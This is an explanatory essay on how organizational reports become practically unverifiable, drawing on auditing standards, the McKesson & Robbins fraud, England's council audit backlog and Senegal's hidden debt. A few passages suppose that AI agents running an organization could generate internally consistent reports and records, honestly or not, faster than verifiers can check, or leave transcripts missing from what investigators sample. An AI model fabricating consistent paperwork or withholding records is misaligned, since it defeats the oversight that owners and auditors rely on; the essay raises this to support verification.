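# Recognizing when an organization's reporting has become practically unverifiable

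## What it means for a report to be unverifiable in practice

Owners, boards, regulators and parliaments seldom see directly what the organizations they oversee are doing. They rely on reports such as accounts, stock lists, safety assessments and statements of debt. These reports are useful only while somebody can check them. Sometimes the people responsible for checking no longer can, even though the reports keep arriving and may look the same as before.

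The principal is the person or body that an organization acts for and that relies on its reports. The reporter is the organization, or the part of it that produces the report. The verifier is whoever checks the report for the principal, such as an auditor, an inspector or an outside evaluator. Accountants use the same three roles under other names. In an assurance engagement, an accountant vouches for somebody else's information. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes this as a relationship between "users", a "responsible party" and a "practitioner". Either the users or the responsible party may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence either way.

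### Four states of a report

Suppose a subsidiary that keeps copper pipe abroad reports 40,000 lengths at the end of the year, and its parent company sends an internal auditor to check. The parent is the principal, the subsidiary is the reporter, and the auditor is the verifier. Once the auditor has counted the pipe, the report is checked, and it is true if the count is 40,000 and false if it is 31,000. If the visit is due in March and it is still January, the report is not yet checked. This auditor may also be unable to check the report at all, because the pipe is spread across 600 building sites and the auditor has two weeks, or because the subsidiary will not unlock the warehouse.

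To a parent organization, a report that nobody has checked yet looks the same as one that its auditor cannot check, because both are marked only by the absence of verification. Waiting helps only with the first kind, so a parent that records both as "pending" may find out very late that some of its reports cannot be checked.

A report is practically unverifiable when the verifier lacks the time, access, skill or money to check it, even if someone better placed could. The 600 sites are a problem of time, and the locked warehouse is a problem of access. The auditor may lack the skill to tell whether the pipe is solid copper or only copper-clad, and if a laboratory could tell, the parent may not have budgeted for one.

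Whether the figure can be verified therefore depends on who is checking. The warehouse foreman could check it in an afternoon. The parent's auditor would have to fly in, get access to the warehouse and spend a few days there. A small shareholder in the parent has only the printed annual report, so cannot verify the figure at all. The answer can also change over time, for example if the number of sites doubles and the auditor's budget does not. Being unverifiable in practice is a weaker condition than being unverifiable in principle. If the subsidiary had sold the pipe and burned its books, perhaps nobody could reconstruct the stock on any budget.

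A verifier can also be wrong about which state a report is in. The classic case, the American drug company McKesson & Robbins, also concerned stock. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members what was known by then. The company's balance sheet for the end of 1937 showed about $44 million of stock, of which some $10 million did not exist, and about $26 million owed by customers, of which some $9 million did not exist. The imaginary goods were crude drugs, and the company recorded them in the same books as the real business of one division. The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit and checked stock sheets, purchase invoices and prices in trade journals. They also received letters, mailed directly to their offices, in which five Canadian suppliers confirmed how much stock they held for the company, but the suppliers were dummies and the letters were forged.

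Comparatively small details exposed the fraud. According to Time magazine, the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, noticed that the insurance did not cover the crude drugs. He then asked the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet about some reports under its name in the company's files and learned that they were fakes. He also found that the department's warehouses were only addresses, one of them a stenographer's.

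The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had the means to make the same inquiries, so the stock was verifiable in practice for them. They had checked it at length, but mostly against papers that came from the people who had invented it. They would have learned more from visiting one of the warehouses than from any further study of those papers.

Current auditing standards rank evidence by its source. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the audits of listed American companies, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The Australian standards board, AUASB, goes further when stock is material, meaning large enough that an error in it could change a reader's decisions. The auditor must attend the physical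 count unless that is impracticable, and must modify the opinion if attendance is impracticable and other evidence is insufficient. When a third party holds the stock, however, AUASB allows the auditor to choose between inspecting it and obtaining a written confirmation from the third party, which is the kind of document that was forged in the Canadian letters.

### The auditors' rule for declaring failure

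Among the professions that verify reports, only financial auditing seems to have a written rule for announcing that a check has failed. The rule is in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705. Countries publish their own editions, and Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), last updated *ISA (UK) 705* (2025) in September 2025.

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has to settle whether the trouble lies in errors found or in evidence missing, and how far it could reach through the accounts. The kind of opinion follows from the two answers:

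| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Auditors issue a qualified opinion when they accept the accounts except for a named matter, and an adverse opinion when they reject them. When they cannot get enough evidence to give any opinion, they formally state this in a disclaimer of opinion.

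An auditor judges errors to be pervasive if they extend beyond particular items, if they are confined to particular items but could make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if they concern disclosures fundamental to a reader's understanding. If the auditor cannot count the subsidiary's copper pipe, and the pipe is a tenth of what the subsidiary owns, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. But if pipe is nearly everything it owns, the gap is pervasive even though it affects only one line of the accounts.

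An auditor decides whether to disclaim an opinion by considering the errors that the accounts could contain. A disclaimer does not mean that the auditor has found anything wrong, and the accounts may be correct to the cent. But the auditor's involvement gives readers no assurance either. Under ISA 705, the auditor must say that he or she "was engaged to audit" the accounts, not that he or she audited them, and may not give a clean opinion on any individual item in the same report.

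American government auditors apply the same idea under their own standards, including to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Its inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), disclaimed an opinion on the accounts for fiscal 2025, as in earlier years, because the department could not provide sufficient reliable evidence. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, writes of "decades of unauditable financial statements". In November 2026 The Straits Times (2026), in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, reported that the department had failed again, although 14 of its 25 separately reporting units, which hold 56% of its assets, had passed. The administration was meanwhile asking Congress for a record $1.5 trillion in defense spending. A principal who receives a disclaimer knows that nobody could vouch for the accounts, but is not obliged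 to act. Congress responded by setting a ten-year deadline, which falls in the fiscal year that starts in October 2027.

ISA 705 also requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion in "extremely rare circumstances" where there is enough evidence about each uncertainty, but the uncertainties may interact and their possible combined effect makes it impossible to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole. For example, the value of the pipe might depend on a building contract that the subsidiary may lose, its bank loan on the value of the pipe, and its ability to carry out the contract on the loan. An auditor could document each of these thoroughly and still be unable to judge their combined effect. Coverage, the share of reported claims that somebody has independently checked, could be 100% in such a case. It is easy to compute and a principal should probably want it, but it can be high even when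 relying on the report is unwise.

If management restricts the audit, for instance by keeping the auditor from the stock count, the auditor must first ask management to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell those charged with governance, typically the board, and look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If they are also pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where the law and the circumstances permit, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the American counterpart, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion rather than qualify it when a client's restrictions significantly limit the audit.

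The president of McKesson & Robbins asked the auditors not to write to the company's customers, and they did not. ISA 705 now lists a ban on such letters as an example of a limit imposed by management. But the steps it prescribes in response begin only if the auditor thinks the limit is likely to affect the opinion, and the auditors in 1937 considered the letters unnecessary because the accounts in question looked excellent. A rule about missing evidence is therefore of little help to an auditor who has been given convincing forgeries.

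Every audit relies partly on the reporter's word. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish edition of the standard on written statements by management, requires managers to confirm that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions. This confirmation is never sufficient evidence by itself, but the auditor needs it because other evidence alone cannot establish that management has handed over everything. Completeness, the claim that a report omits nothing it should contain, is therefore hard to check. If managers will not sign, or if the auditor doubts their integrity so much that the signature is unreliable, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. The possible errors are then treated as pervasive, and the auditor does not need to trace them to particular items.

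FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2025) governs how auditors assess risks before they test a company's figures, and it recognizes that this assessment may raise doubts about whether the auditor can obtain the evidence for an opinion at all. It gives two examples. In one, the auditor is so worried about management's integrity that "an audit cannot be conducted". In the other, which involves no dishonesty, a company has changed its computer systems badly, with little oversight from its leaders, and the auditor has serious concerns about the state of its records. This is the closest auditing standards come to an early warning, and it is based on the condition of the record-keeping, which an auditor can observe before any reported number turns out to be wrong.

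### Four candidate signs

A disclaimer usually arrives after the year is over and the check has already failed. Principals would want to know sooner, and about reports of many kinds besides accounts. Four signs are plausible candidates, though only a comparison of real cases can show whether they hold up:

- There are more reports than the verifier can check. Throughput, the amount of reporting a verifier can check in a given time, stays where it was while the reporting grows, and coverage falls.
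- The verifier can reach the evidence only through the reporter. Documents, data and interviews all come by way of the organization under examination, which can then shape what the verifier sees.
- The checks need abilities that the verifier lacks. The verifier has to trust the reporter's own experts or take the result on faith.
- There are fewer physical anchors, meaning facts in the world, such as a sealed container or a counted stock, against which somebody can compare the report. Records then have only other records to agree with.

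Reports may become unverifiable in practice in organizations run largely by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, because agents can produce both reports and the records behind them faster than people can read them. In an ordinary company, the invoice, the delivery note and the stock card come from different people, often at different firms, which is much of why agreement between them is informative. To imitate such agreement, the forgers at McKesson & Robbins needed seven dummy firms and, allegedly, four brothers under assumed names. When agents write every document in the chain, honestly or not, they can make the paperwork consistent with almost no effort.

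Auditors already meet a milder form of this problem in heavily automated businesses. The FRC gives the example of a telephone company. An auditor typically cannot verify its revenue from the transactions alone, because the evidence of a call "does not exist in a form that is observable". The auditor instead tests the controls to see whether the company's systems capture each call and bill it correctly. This works as long as the auditor understands the controls and can test them. If agents run the controls as well, the auditor needs a way to test the agents.

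AI helps verifiers too. The Straits Times quotes Jules Hurst, the US defense department's chief financial officer, as calling passing the audit "ultimately a time problem", and he expects AI to let auditors test more data. The increase could be large, but it would help less when all of a verifier's evidence comes from the reporting organization, because under AS 1105 more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

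## The backlog of unaudited council accounts in England

Every council in England must publish accounts each year and have an independent auditor examine them. Auditors finished 97% of these audits in time for councils to publish their 2015-16 accounts by the legal deadline, but only about 1% for 2022-23. This happened mainly because auditors had more work than they could do and more kept arriving, rather than because of concealment.

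### How the auditors fell behind

Until 2015 a public body called the Audit Commission oversaw council audits. Parliament abolished it and divided its duties among several organizations, and private firms took over the audits. A company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) hires the firms for nearly all the larger local bodies, which include police, fire and national park authorities as well as councils. According to Civil Service World's *MHCLG 'needs new regulator' to oversee council audit work*, a minister credited the abolition with cutting councils' audit fees by 40%.

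The savings did not last. The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, traced the decline to several causes in its *Progress update* (2023). Firms had won their contracts in 2017 in a competition that gave price half the marks, and by 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee thought the fees were unrelated to the cost of the work. Each audit also took more work, because councils had taken on more complicated and commercial activities and the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, had pressed firms to do more checking after a run of corporate failures. Valuing council offices and swimming pools took more effort than the risk justified.

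There were also too few auditors. Only a "key audit partner" may sign off a council's audit, and most of these partners were over 50. Between spring 2021 and January 2023, 20 new partners registered, but the total rose only from 98 to 99, so about 19 must have left. PSAA told local bodies to expect fees to rise by 150% from 2023-24.

In *Local audit reform* (2024), MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government, also complained of poor coordination, since seven organizations had some oversight of the system and none was clearly responsible for it. But the ministry did not want to bring back the Audit Commission, which it thought had grown too expansive and lost councils' trust.

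The pandemic made all this worse but cannot fully explain it. The Audit Reform Lab, a research group that studied more than 300 councils from 2018 to 2024, found that English audits performed notably worse than those in Scotland and Wales, which went through the same pandemic with different audit systems.

By 30 November 2022, 632 audit opinions were overdue. The backlog peaked on 30 September 2023, when PSAA (2023) counted 918. Auditors had delivered only 5 of the 467 opinions due that day, and another 456 were outstanding from earlier years.

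### The arithmetic of an overloaded verifier

If auditors receive *a* sets of accounts a year but can complete only a smaller number, *b*, the backlog grows by *a* − *b* sets every year, without limit.

If 470 accounts are due each year, roughly the number in England, and auditors can complete only 300, the backlog is 170 after one year, 340 after two and 850 after five. If auditors always take the oldest accounts first, they finish 300 of the first year's 470 sets within the year, or 64%. In the second year they must first clear the 170 left over, so they finish only 130 new sets, or 28%. In the third year the leftovers exceed their whole capacity and they finish no new accounts on time. Someone who watched only the on-time percentage would think the auditors' output had collapsed, although they completed 300 audits every year. From then on the percentage stays at zero and is useless as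 a measure, while the backlog keeps growing by 170 a year.

If auditors took the newest accounts first instead, they would finish 64% on time every year but would never audit the other 170.

Even if the auditors in the example can complete 470 audits a year by the end of five years, the backlog stops growing but stays at 850, and a new set of accounts still waits almost two years to be audited. To clear the backlog over another five years, they would need to complete 640 audits a year, more than twice their original rate.

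The real figures were worse than the example. The backlog rose from 632 to 918 opinions in ten months. Another 467 opinions fell due in that time, so auditors must have delivered about 181. At that pace, they would complete fewer than half of the accounts due each year.

In practice *b* is the auditors' available hours divided by the hours each audit takes, so heavier requirements reduce it even if no auditor leaves. Bad drafts from councils also reduce it, and the National Audit Office had no published data on the quality or punctuality of these drafts. The backlog figures alone therefore cannot show who was to blame. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, told Parliament that the problem was the audit system, not how councils were governed. The same arithmetic applies to investigators who have to read AI agents' logs, but the volume of logs can grow much faster than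 the number of councils.

### Three disclaimers of the national accounts

Council accounts also feed into the Whole of Government Accounts, in which the Treasury combines the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies for Parliament. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, audits the combined accounts. In autumn 2024 Davies issued a disclaimer of opinion on those for 2022-23, the first in their history, and did the same for the next two years. The National Audit Office blamed the backlog in English councils' audits. Its counts of what English local authorities supplied are as follows:

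| Accounts for | 2022-23 | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities that should have supplied audited data | 426 | 407 | 408 |
| Supplied audited data | 43 (10%) | 16 (4%) | 21 (5%) |
| Supplied unaudited data | 196 (46%) | 224 (55%) | 280 (69%) |
| Supplied nothing | 187 (44%) | 167 (41%) | 107 (26%) |

Fewer councils are missing from the Whole of Government Accounts, but nearly all of the improvement comes from unaudited figures. The Treasury would not have gained much by waiting for the audits. In the audit report printed in HM Treasury's *Whole of Government Accounts 2024–25* (2026), Davies noted that 127 of the 280 authorities with unaudited data later received disclaimers from their own auditors.

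Across the public sector, 145 bodies supplied no data for 2024-25 and 338 supplied unaudited data. Davies judged that each of these gaps could be material and pervasive, which calls for a disclaimer under the auditors' rules.

The Treasury argues that little data is missing, and estimates the gap at 4.1% of assets and 1.0% of liabilities. But it bases such estimates on each body's last return, and 55 bodies have sent nothing for any year since 2020-21, so the estimates get less reliable with time. Unaudited data is a much larger problem, accounting for £669 billion of assets, about 24% of the total.

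Unaudited figures may be correct. But the Treasury used unaudited data for the Welsh Government in the 2024-25 accounts, and the Welsh Government's auditor later modified the opinion on that government's own accounts because of how it had valued student loans.

Local Government Lawyer's *Local government audit backlog in England blamed* reports that, after the first disclaimer, a Treasury spokesperson said the accounts remained "valuable and reliable". Davies agrees that they are useful but could not establish whether they are reliable.

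### Clearing the backlog by deadline

In February 2024 the Conservative government proposed "backstop" dates, and the Labour government elected that July put them into law. A backstop is a legal deadline by which a local body must publish its accounts with an auditor's opinion of any kind. If the auditor has not gathered enough evidence by then, they issue a disclaimer saying they cannot tell whether the accounts are right, and the auditor and the body move on to the next year's accounts.

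The first backstop, on 13 December 2024, covered every outstanding year up to 2022-23. The second, on 28 February 2025, covered the 2023-24 accounts, and the third, on 27 February 2026, covered those for 2024-25. Three more follow, on 31 January 2027, 30 November 2027 and 30 November 2028.

A disclaimer takes far less work than an audit, so a backstop can remove the backlog even if auditors cannot complete any more audits than before. The backstop worked quickly, and by the end of August 2025, 99% of local bodies had published opinions for all years up to 2022-23, according to McGovern (2025), the minister for local government.

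PSAA sorted the opinions on the later years by type:

| Opinion | 2023-24 accounts, at February 2025 | 2023-24 accounts, a year later | 2024-25 accounts, at February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (clean) | 179 | 184 | 183 |
| Disclaimed because of the backstop | 217 | 243 | 188 |
| Qualified because of the backstop | 8 | 8 | 43 |
| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Not yet delivered | 48 | 18 | 36 |
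| Total | 459 | 460 | 457 |

At the February 2026 deadline, 40% of bodies had a clean opinion and 41% had a disclaimer caused by the backstop. The share with disclaimers has probably risen since, given that 26 of the 31 late opinions on 2023-24 that auditors delivered during the following year were disclaimers. PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026) records that auditors had delivered 440 of the 457 opinions on 2024-25 by 31 July 2026.

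### Why a disclaimed year damages the next one

The figures on a council's balance sheet at the end of one year become its opening balances for the next. If an auditor disclaims the accounts for 2023-24, nobody has checked the opening balances for 2024-25.

Suppose a council reports net assets of £200 million at the start of the year and £195 million at the end, a loss of £5 million. Its auditor checks the closing figure and finds it correct. If the true opening figure was £206 million, the council lost £11 million, and no amount of work on the closing figure would reveal this. The auditor can give a clean opinion on the year's result only by establishing the opening figure, which means doing some of the work that auditors skipped when they disclaimed the earlier accounts.

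If auditors can check every closing balance, the damage from a single disclaimed year should fade once they have checked the balances at both ends of a year. But some balances depend on entries made over many years, such as the split between reserves a council may spend and reserves it may not. If nobody audited several of those years, the auditor may have to go back through them. The audit firm Grant Thornton's *After the backstop* calls rebuilding assurance "difficult and unprecedented territory" and treats reserves as especially hard.

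Recovery therefore tends to go in steps, from a disclaimer to a qualified opinion and then to a clean one. McGovern (2026) reported that at the February 2026 backstop, 9% of published opinions had moved from disclaimed to qualified, and almost 3% had become clean again.

### Timely reports or checked reports

The government argues that the backstops restored the habit of reporting on time. Local bodies published 84% of opinions by the first deadline, 87% by the second and 91% by the third, and McGovern considers this the base for rebuilding assurance. CIPFA, the accountancy body for the public sector, adds that spreading the recovery over several annual audits rather than one makes a new backlog less likely. Giving up on old accounts also lets an auditor spend 2026 checking whether a council is running out of money now, instead of working on its books from 2021.

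Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, said in Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts again* that the plans had "so far served to increase the number of disclaimed opinions" and that the lack of transparency would make councils' precarious finances worse. PSAA's *Local audit reform strategy* (2024) said that hundreds of disclaimers were necessary because the existing arrangements had failed to solve the problem, and that for some bodies they would probably continue for years.

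The 91% is not comparable with the 97% of 2015-16, because it includes disclaimers and the deadline came eleven months after the end of the financial year, rather than six. The share of bodies with a clean opinion is a better measure of assurance, and it rose from 39% at the second backstop to 40% at the third. The rise in qualified opinions from 8 to 43 is more encouraging.

The backstops gave up a great deal of checking, as critics say, and much of it will probably never be done, but most of it was not happening anyway. A council's accounts are unchecked whether its audit is three years late or the auditor has issued a disclaimer, but the public is better informed after a disclaimer. People then know that the auditor has stopped trying for that year, whereas with a late audit they could assume that an opinion was still coming.

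### Rebuilding the audits

The government gave itself five years to rebuild assurance and at first hoped that most of the disclaimers would fall in the first two. In December 2025 McGovern conceded that progress was slower and that many bodies would also receive disclaimers for 2025-26 and 2026-27. The government now aims to eliminate disclaimers caused by the backstops by the end of 2027-28. Davies expects the recovery to take several annual audits and may have to disclaim or qualify the Whole of Government Accounts again in the meantime.

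Parliament passed an act in April 2026 that creates a Local Audit Office to put one organization in charge. The office will appoint auditors, oversee the quality of their work and coordinate the system. The government planned to set it up in autumn 2026 and transfer the backstop program to it in April 2027. Its chair, Bill Butler, started in July 2026 and remains chair of PSAA.

A new office does not by itself add auditors. The act also allows public provision of audit, which the Audit Reform Lab strongly recommends so that councils do not depend entirely on private firms. The government has raised the size thresholds in the audit rules to free some of the firms' time, and is paying £49 million in grants to help clear the backlog and rebuild assurance.

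Another reform may have the opposite effect. In July 2026 the ministry announced plans to replace 134 councils with 38 larger ones. This would leave fewer accounts to audit, but the new councils would inherit opening balances from the old ones. Where an auditor has disclaimed those balances, the lack of assurance would presumably carry over into a larger set of accounts.

### When the failure became visible

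According to the National Audit Office, the share of audits finished on time in each year from 2015-16 to 2021-22 was 97%, 95%, 87%, 57%, 45%, 9% and 12%. The fall to 87% in 2017-18 is explained by the government cutting the time between draft and audited accounts from three months to two. The fall to 57% in 2018-19 has no such explanation, since auditors had the same two months as the year before and the deadline, 31 July 2019, came well before the pandemic. For the 2019-20 accounts, auditors had three months but finished only 45% on time.

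The failure was visible in the figures by the summer of 2019, and PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* dates the growing concern to that year. Sir Tony Redmond recommended a new oversight body in his 2020 independent review for the government, and the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee both reported on the delays in 2021. When the rate fell to 9% that autumn, the ministry told the committee that it had expected a significantly worse result than the year before.

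The first responses mostly accommodated the shortfall. The government extended the deadlines several times. The Treasury had required councils with more than £500 million of spending or assets to supply audited data for the national accounts. It raised that threshold to £2 billion, which it expected to excuse 159 organizations. The national accounts for 2019-20 already contained unaudited data from 29 local authorities.

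No one formally declared the failure until autumn 2024, when the Whole of Government Accounts received their first disclaimer, about five years after the failure was visible in the figures. The delay was partly due to a gap in the rules. Auditors declare missing evidence only in their opinions, and the law set no explicit date by which a council's auditor had to give one. A council without an opinion only had to publish a notice explaining the delay, so its auditor could be years behind without having to declare that the check had failed. The backstops closed that gap, and auditors issued hundreds of disclaimers within months.

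## Hidden government debt in Senegal

Senegal's government told its lenders that it owed 74.4% of GDP at the end of 2023. It has since raised the figure to 111.0%, so the original reports left out about a third of the debt. The lenders included the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which also reviews governments' economies. Anyone can see when an English council's audit opinion is late, but Senegal's debt figures kept appearing, with no obvious sign that anything was missing.

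### How the missing debt came to light

Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president in April 2024, after the opposition won the election, and ordered an audit of the public finances. The IMF's *Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes* (2026) says that Senegal audits its debt at the start of each presidential term but has no other systematic way of checking it. SenePlus' *LE GRAND DÉVOILEMENT DES COMPTES PUBLICS* reports that the economy minister announced the first results later in 2024. Central government debt at the end of 2023, excluding some semi-public bodies, was 83.7% of GDP, compared with the 73.6% the previous government had announced. Africanews (2026) reported that the new government accused former president Macky Sall's administration of concealing the true figures. Sall has denied wrongdoing.

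The Court of Auditors, the country's public audit office, then examined the finances from 2019 to March 2024. In February 2025 it put the debt at 99.67% of GDP, and Senegal's dollar bonds fell the same day, according to Cyprus Mail (2025). The audit firm Forvis Mazars reviewed the debt again, and in August the IMF (2025) reported that the government had revised the figure to 111.0% as a result.

| Source of the figure | Debt covered | Share of GDP |
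|---|---|---|
| Previous government | Central government, end of 2023 | 74.4% |
| New government, 2024 | Central government without some semi-public bodies, end of 2023 | 83.7% |
| Court of Auditors, February 2025 | Total outstanding debt, end of 2023 | 99.7% |
| Government after the Forvis Mazars review, August 2025 | Central government, end of 2023 | 111.0% |
| IMF, November 2025 | Whole public sector, end of 2024 | 132% |

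The 132% figure is not comparable with the others because it covers a later year and a wider group of borrowers, and includes unpaid bills worth 4% of GDP. The IMF estimates the undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion, and some analysts put it closer to $13 billion, according to Reuters' *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026).

The reported budget deficits were wrong too. The previous government had announced an average deficit of 5.5% of GDP for 2019 to 2023, and the new one put it at 10.4%. If a government hides both a loan and the spending that the loan financed, its debt and deficit figures still agree, so comparing them may not reveal the omissions.

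Disclosure led the IMF to freeze a $1.8 billion lending program. The new government could at least blame its predecessor, which would have faced both the freeze and the blame if it had disclosed the debt itself. Senegal's timing fits a pattern that Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues found in *Hidden Debt Revelations*, in which hidden debt builds up in good times and tends to surface in bad ones, often during IMF programs and defaults. Governments understate their external debt by 1% of GDP on average, according to a description of the same research by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute.

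### Existence and completeness

Auditors call the claims that a set of accounts implies "assertions". Two of these are existence, the claim that everything in the accounts is real, and completeness, the claim that nothing is missing. Senegal's accounts failed on completeness because they left out debt, whereas those of McKesson & Robbins failed on existence because they included imaginary drugs. An organization can look richer than it is by inventing assets or omitting debts, so auditors worry mostly about existence when they check assets and about completeness when they check debts.

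Auditors test the two assertions, existence and completeness, in opposite directions. To test existence, an auditor picks entries in the ledger and looks for the documents behind them, such as a signed loan agreement or a bank statement. An entry may be invented if nothing supports it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start with documents from outside the ledger, because checking the ledger's own entries can't reveal a loan that was never recorded. The auditor then looks for the entry that matches each document, and a missing entry suggests an omission.

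If a ledger lists 900 loans and 18 of them are invented, an auditor who properly checks 150 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one invented loan. If instead all 900 loans are real but the government has left out another 100, no sample from the ledger can include an omitted loan. Even an auditor who checked all 900, for 100% coverage of the ledger, would miss a tenth of the government's loans. Investigators who sample AI agents' transcripts face the same problem when some transcripts are already missing from the set.

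To find omissions, auditors therefore need a second list that the reporter did not compile. Lenders' own records are the obvious choice. Auditors also check what each payment made after the end of the year was for, since a borrower who hides a loan usually still has to repay it.

Some of the Court's findings are of this kind. According to SenePlus' *SCANDALES DANS LES COMPTES DE L'ÉTAT*, the Court found 305.94 billion CFA francs (roughly $500 million) of 2023 debt repayments missing from the state's accounts. One government office's data also showed 696.7 billion francs more spending from project loans than the official fiscal table. The second list can therefore come from inside the organization, as long as the people who keep it don't copy the first. But one extra list may not be enough. The Court also found that 114 billion francs of borrowed money never reached the Treasury, so an auditor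 who checked only the Treasury's receipts would have missed that loan.

### What the lenders had on record

The World Bank's statistics on what developing countries owe abroad are based largely on the borrowers' own reports. Kessler (2025), in *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics*, compared the editions from before and after Senegal's correction. Senegal had reported $17 billion of external public debt for the end of 2023, leaving out about $5.5 billion, or roughly a quarter of the true total. The gap equaled 16% of GDP, similar to Zambia's in 2021.

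The government had mostly disclosed the loans it signed and their amounts, but not all the money it then drew from them. The newer edition adds a large amount of signed loans, $1.5 billion, only for 2023. Disorder may explain some of the omission, since the IMF's review of the statistics found that the debt office did not directly oversee some projects that foreign lenders financed. The numbers alone cannot show how much of the omission was deliberate.

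The lenders were well known. About $1 billion of the missing debt was owed to Chinese lenders and about $500 million to French ones, and Senegal had also underreported large loans from regional institutions such as the African Export-Import Bank. The press had reported a $430 million loan from that bank in 2023. Each lender presumably knew what it had paid out. The World Bank and the G7 governments compared borrowers' and lenders' records in 2023 and 2025 but found only small discrepancies, which Kessler finds hard to reconcile with the gaps in Senegal's figures.

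### Estimating the loans on neither list

A second list identifies particular omissions, and under some conditions it also allows an estimate of how many items are on neither list.

Suppose a finance ministry's ledger lists 900 loans. An auditor asks a number of lenders for their records and compiles a list of 300 loans, of which 270 are also in the ledger. The other 30 are omissions that the auditor can name. If the 300 are a fair sample of all the government's loans, the ledger contains about 270/300, or 90%, of them. Its 900 loans are then 90% of the total, which must be about 1,000. In general,

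total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 900 × 300 / 270 = 1,000

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of items on both. About 100 loans are therefore missing from the ledger, and about 70 of these are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that a loan missing from the ledger is just as likely to be on the lenders' list as a loan the ledger includes. Secret loans break this condition. Suppose the government has another 200 loans from lenders who have agreed to keep quiet. These loans are on neither list, so *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* stay the same, and the auditor still estimates 1,000 loans when there are 1,200. Writing to more lenders will not help if the secretive ones do not answer.

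The estimate can also be too low if the lenders' list is partly a copy of the ministry's. All 300 loans may then match, and the formula gives a total of 900, with no loans missing. Clerical errors can make the estimate too high. If the auditor fails to match 20 of the 270 shared loans because the names are spelled differently, the estimate rises to 1,080, which includes 80 loans that do not exist.

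The Senegalese government had disclosed the loans behind most of the external debt that Kessler traced, but had left out payments under them. Counting loans would therefore have missed this debt, even with perfect records from every lender. An auditor would have had to list and compare the individual payments.

### Why the IMF did not notice

The IMF approved its $1.8 billion program for Senegal in June 2023, when the government was already reporting far less debt than it had. Afrique XXI's *Senegal’s Hidden Debt and the IMF’s Blind Spots* argues that the true figures would have ruled out the loan. In March 2025 Edward Gemayel, who led the IMF's team for Senegal, acknowledged a "shared responsibility" but said "We are not auditors" and that the IMF could not have suspected the underreporting. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* also says that the IMF relies on data from national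 authorities. In December 2025 its communications director, Julie Kozack, told reporters that an internal review was examining how the discrepancies "went undetected", according to Campos, Shalal and George.

Peter Doyle, a former senior IMF economist, rejects this defense. He writes that IMF staff are formally required to vouch for the data behind a program and may not use other people's assurances as an excuse (Doyle, 2025).

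Public data also contained signs of a problem. Kessler calculates that Senegal signed loans worth 84% of GDP from 2018 to 2023, the third-highest figure in the developing world. The money it appeared to have drawn came to only 51% of GDP. Governments draw loans gradually, so some gap is normal, and Kessler does not treat this one as proof. But it was large and growing fast, and anyone could have calculated it without access to lenders' records. An opinion article, SenePlus' *RESTAURER LE POUVOIR DES ORGANES DE CONTROLE, UN GAGE DE BONNE GOUVERNANCE*, adds that the Court of Auditors had made the same observations in a 2022 audit of the debt from 2018 to 2020. People could probably have suspected a problem from these signs, though measuring it would have been much harder.

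An investor who held Senegal's bonds could not have checked the debt. The Court and Forvis Mazars were able to check it with the help of a government that wanted the answer. To check it in 2023, IMF staff would have had to persuade the lenders to share their records, or make the previous government's cooperation a condition of the loan. They had more power to do this than most verifiers, but they would first have needed to doubt the reported figures.

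### Letting each creditor check

Another approach is to let creditors check that the total includes what they are owed. Several crypto exchanges adopted a version of this after a rival, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 without enough assets to repay its customers. An exchange owes its customers their balances, so it can look solvent by leaving some of them out of the total. A "proof of liabilities" makes this risky because customers can check whether their own balances were counted.

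Suppose an exchange owes four customers 10, 20, 5 and 40 coins. It computes a hash for each account, a short code derived from the customer's identity and balance. In practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. The exchange then combines the accounts in pairs, giving each pair a total (30 and 45) and a new hash computed from the two accounts' hashes. Finally, it combines the two pairs and publishes the result, a total of 75 and a single hash.

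The customer who is owed 20 receives the hash and balance of the account paired with hers, and the hash and total of the other pair. She can use these to recompute the published result. If her result matches the published one, her 20 coins are part of the 75. With a million customers, she would need only about 20 steps, because each step doubles the number of accounts covered.

If the exchange leaves out the customer with 40 coins and publishes a total of 35, it cannot give him any set of hashes that leads from his balance to the published result. It could still cheat by adding a fictitious customer with a balance of −40, so better versions also prove cryptographically that no balance is negative.

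The exchange gets caught only if an omitted customer checks. If each customer does so with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance that none of *k* omitted customers checks is (1 − *c*)^*k*, and the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*

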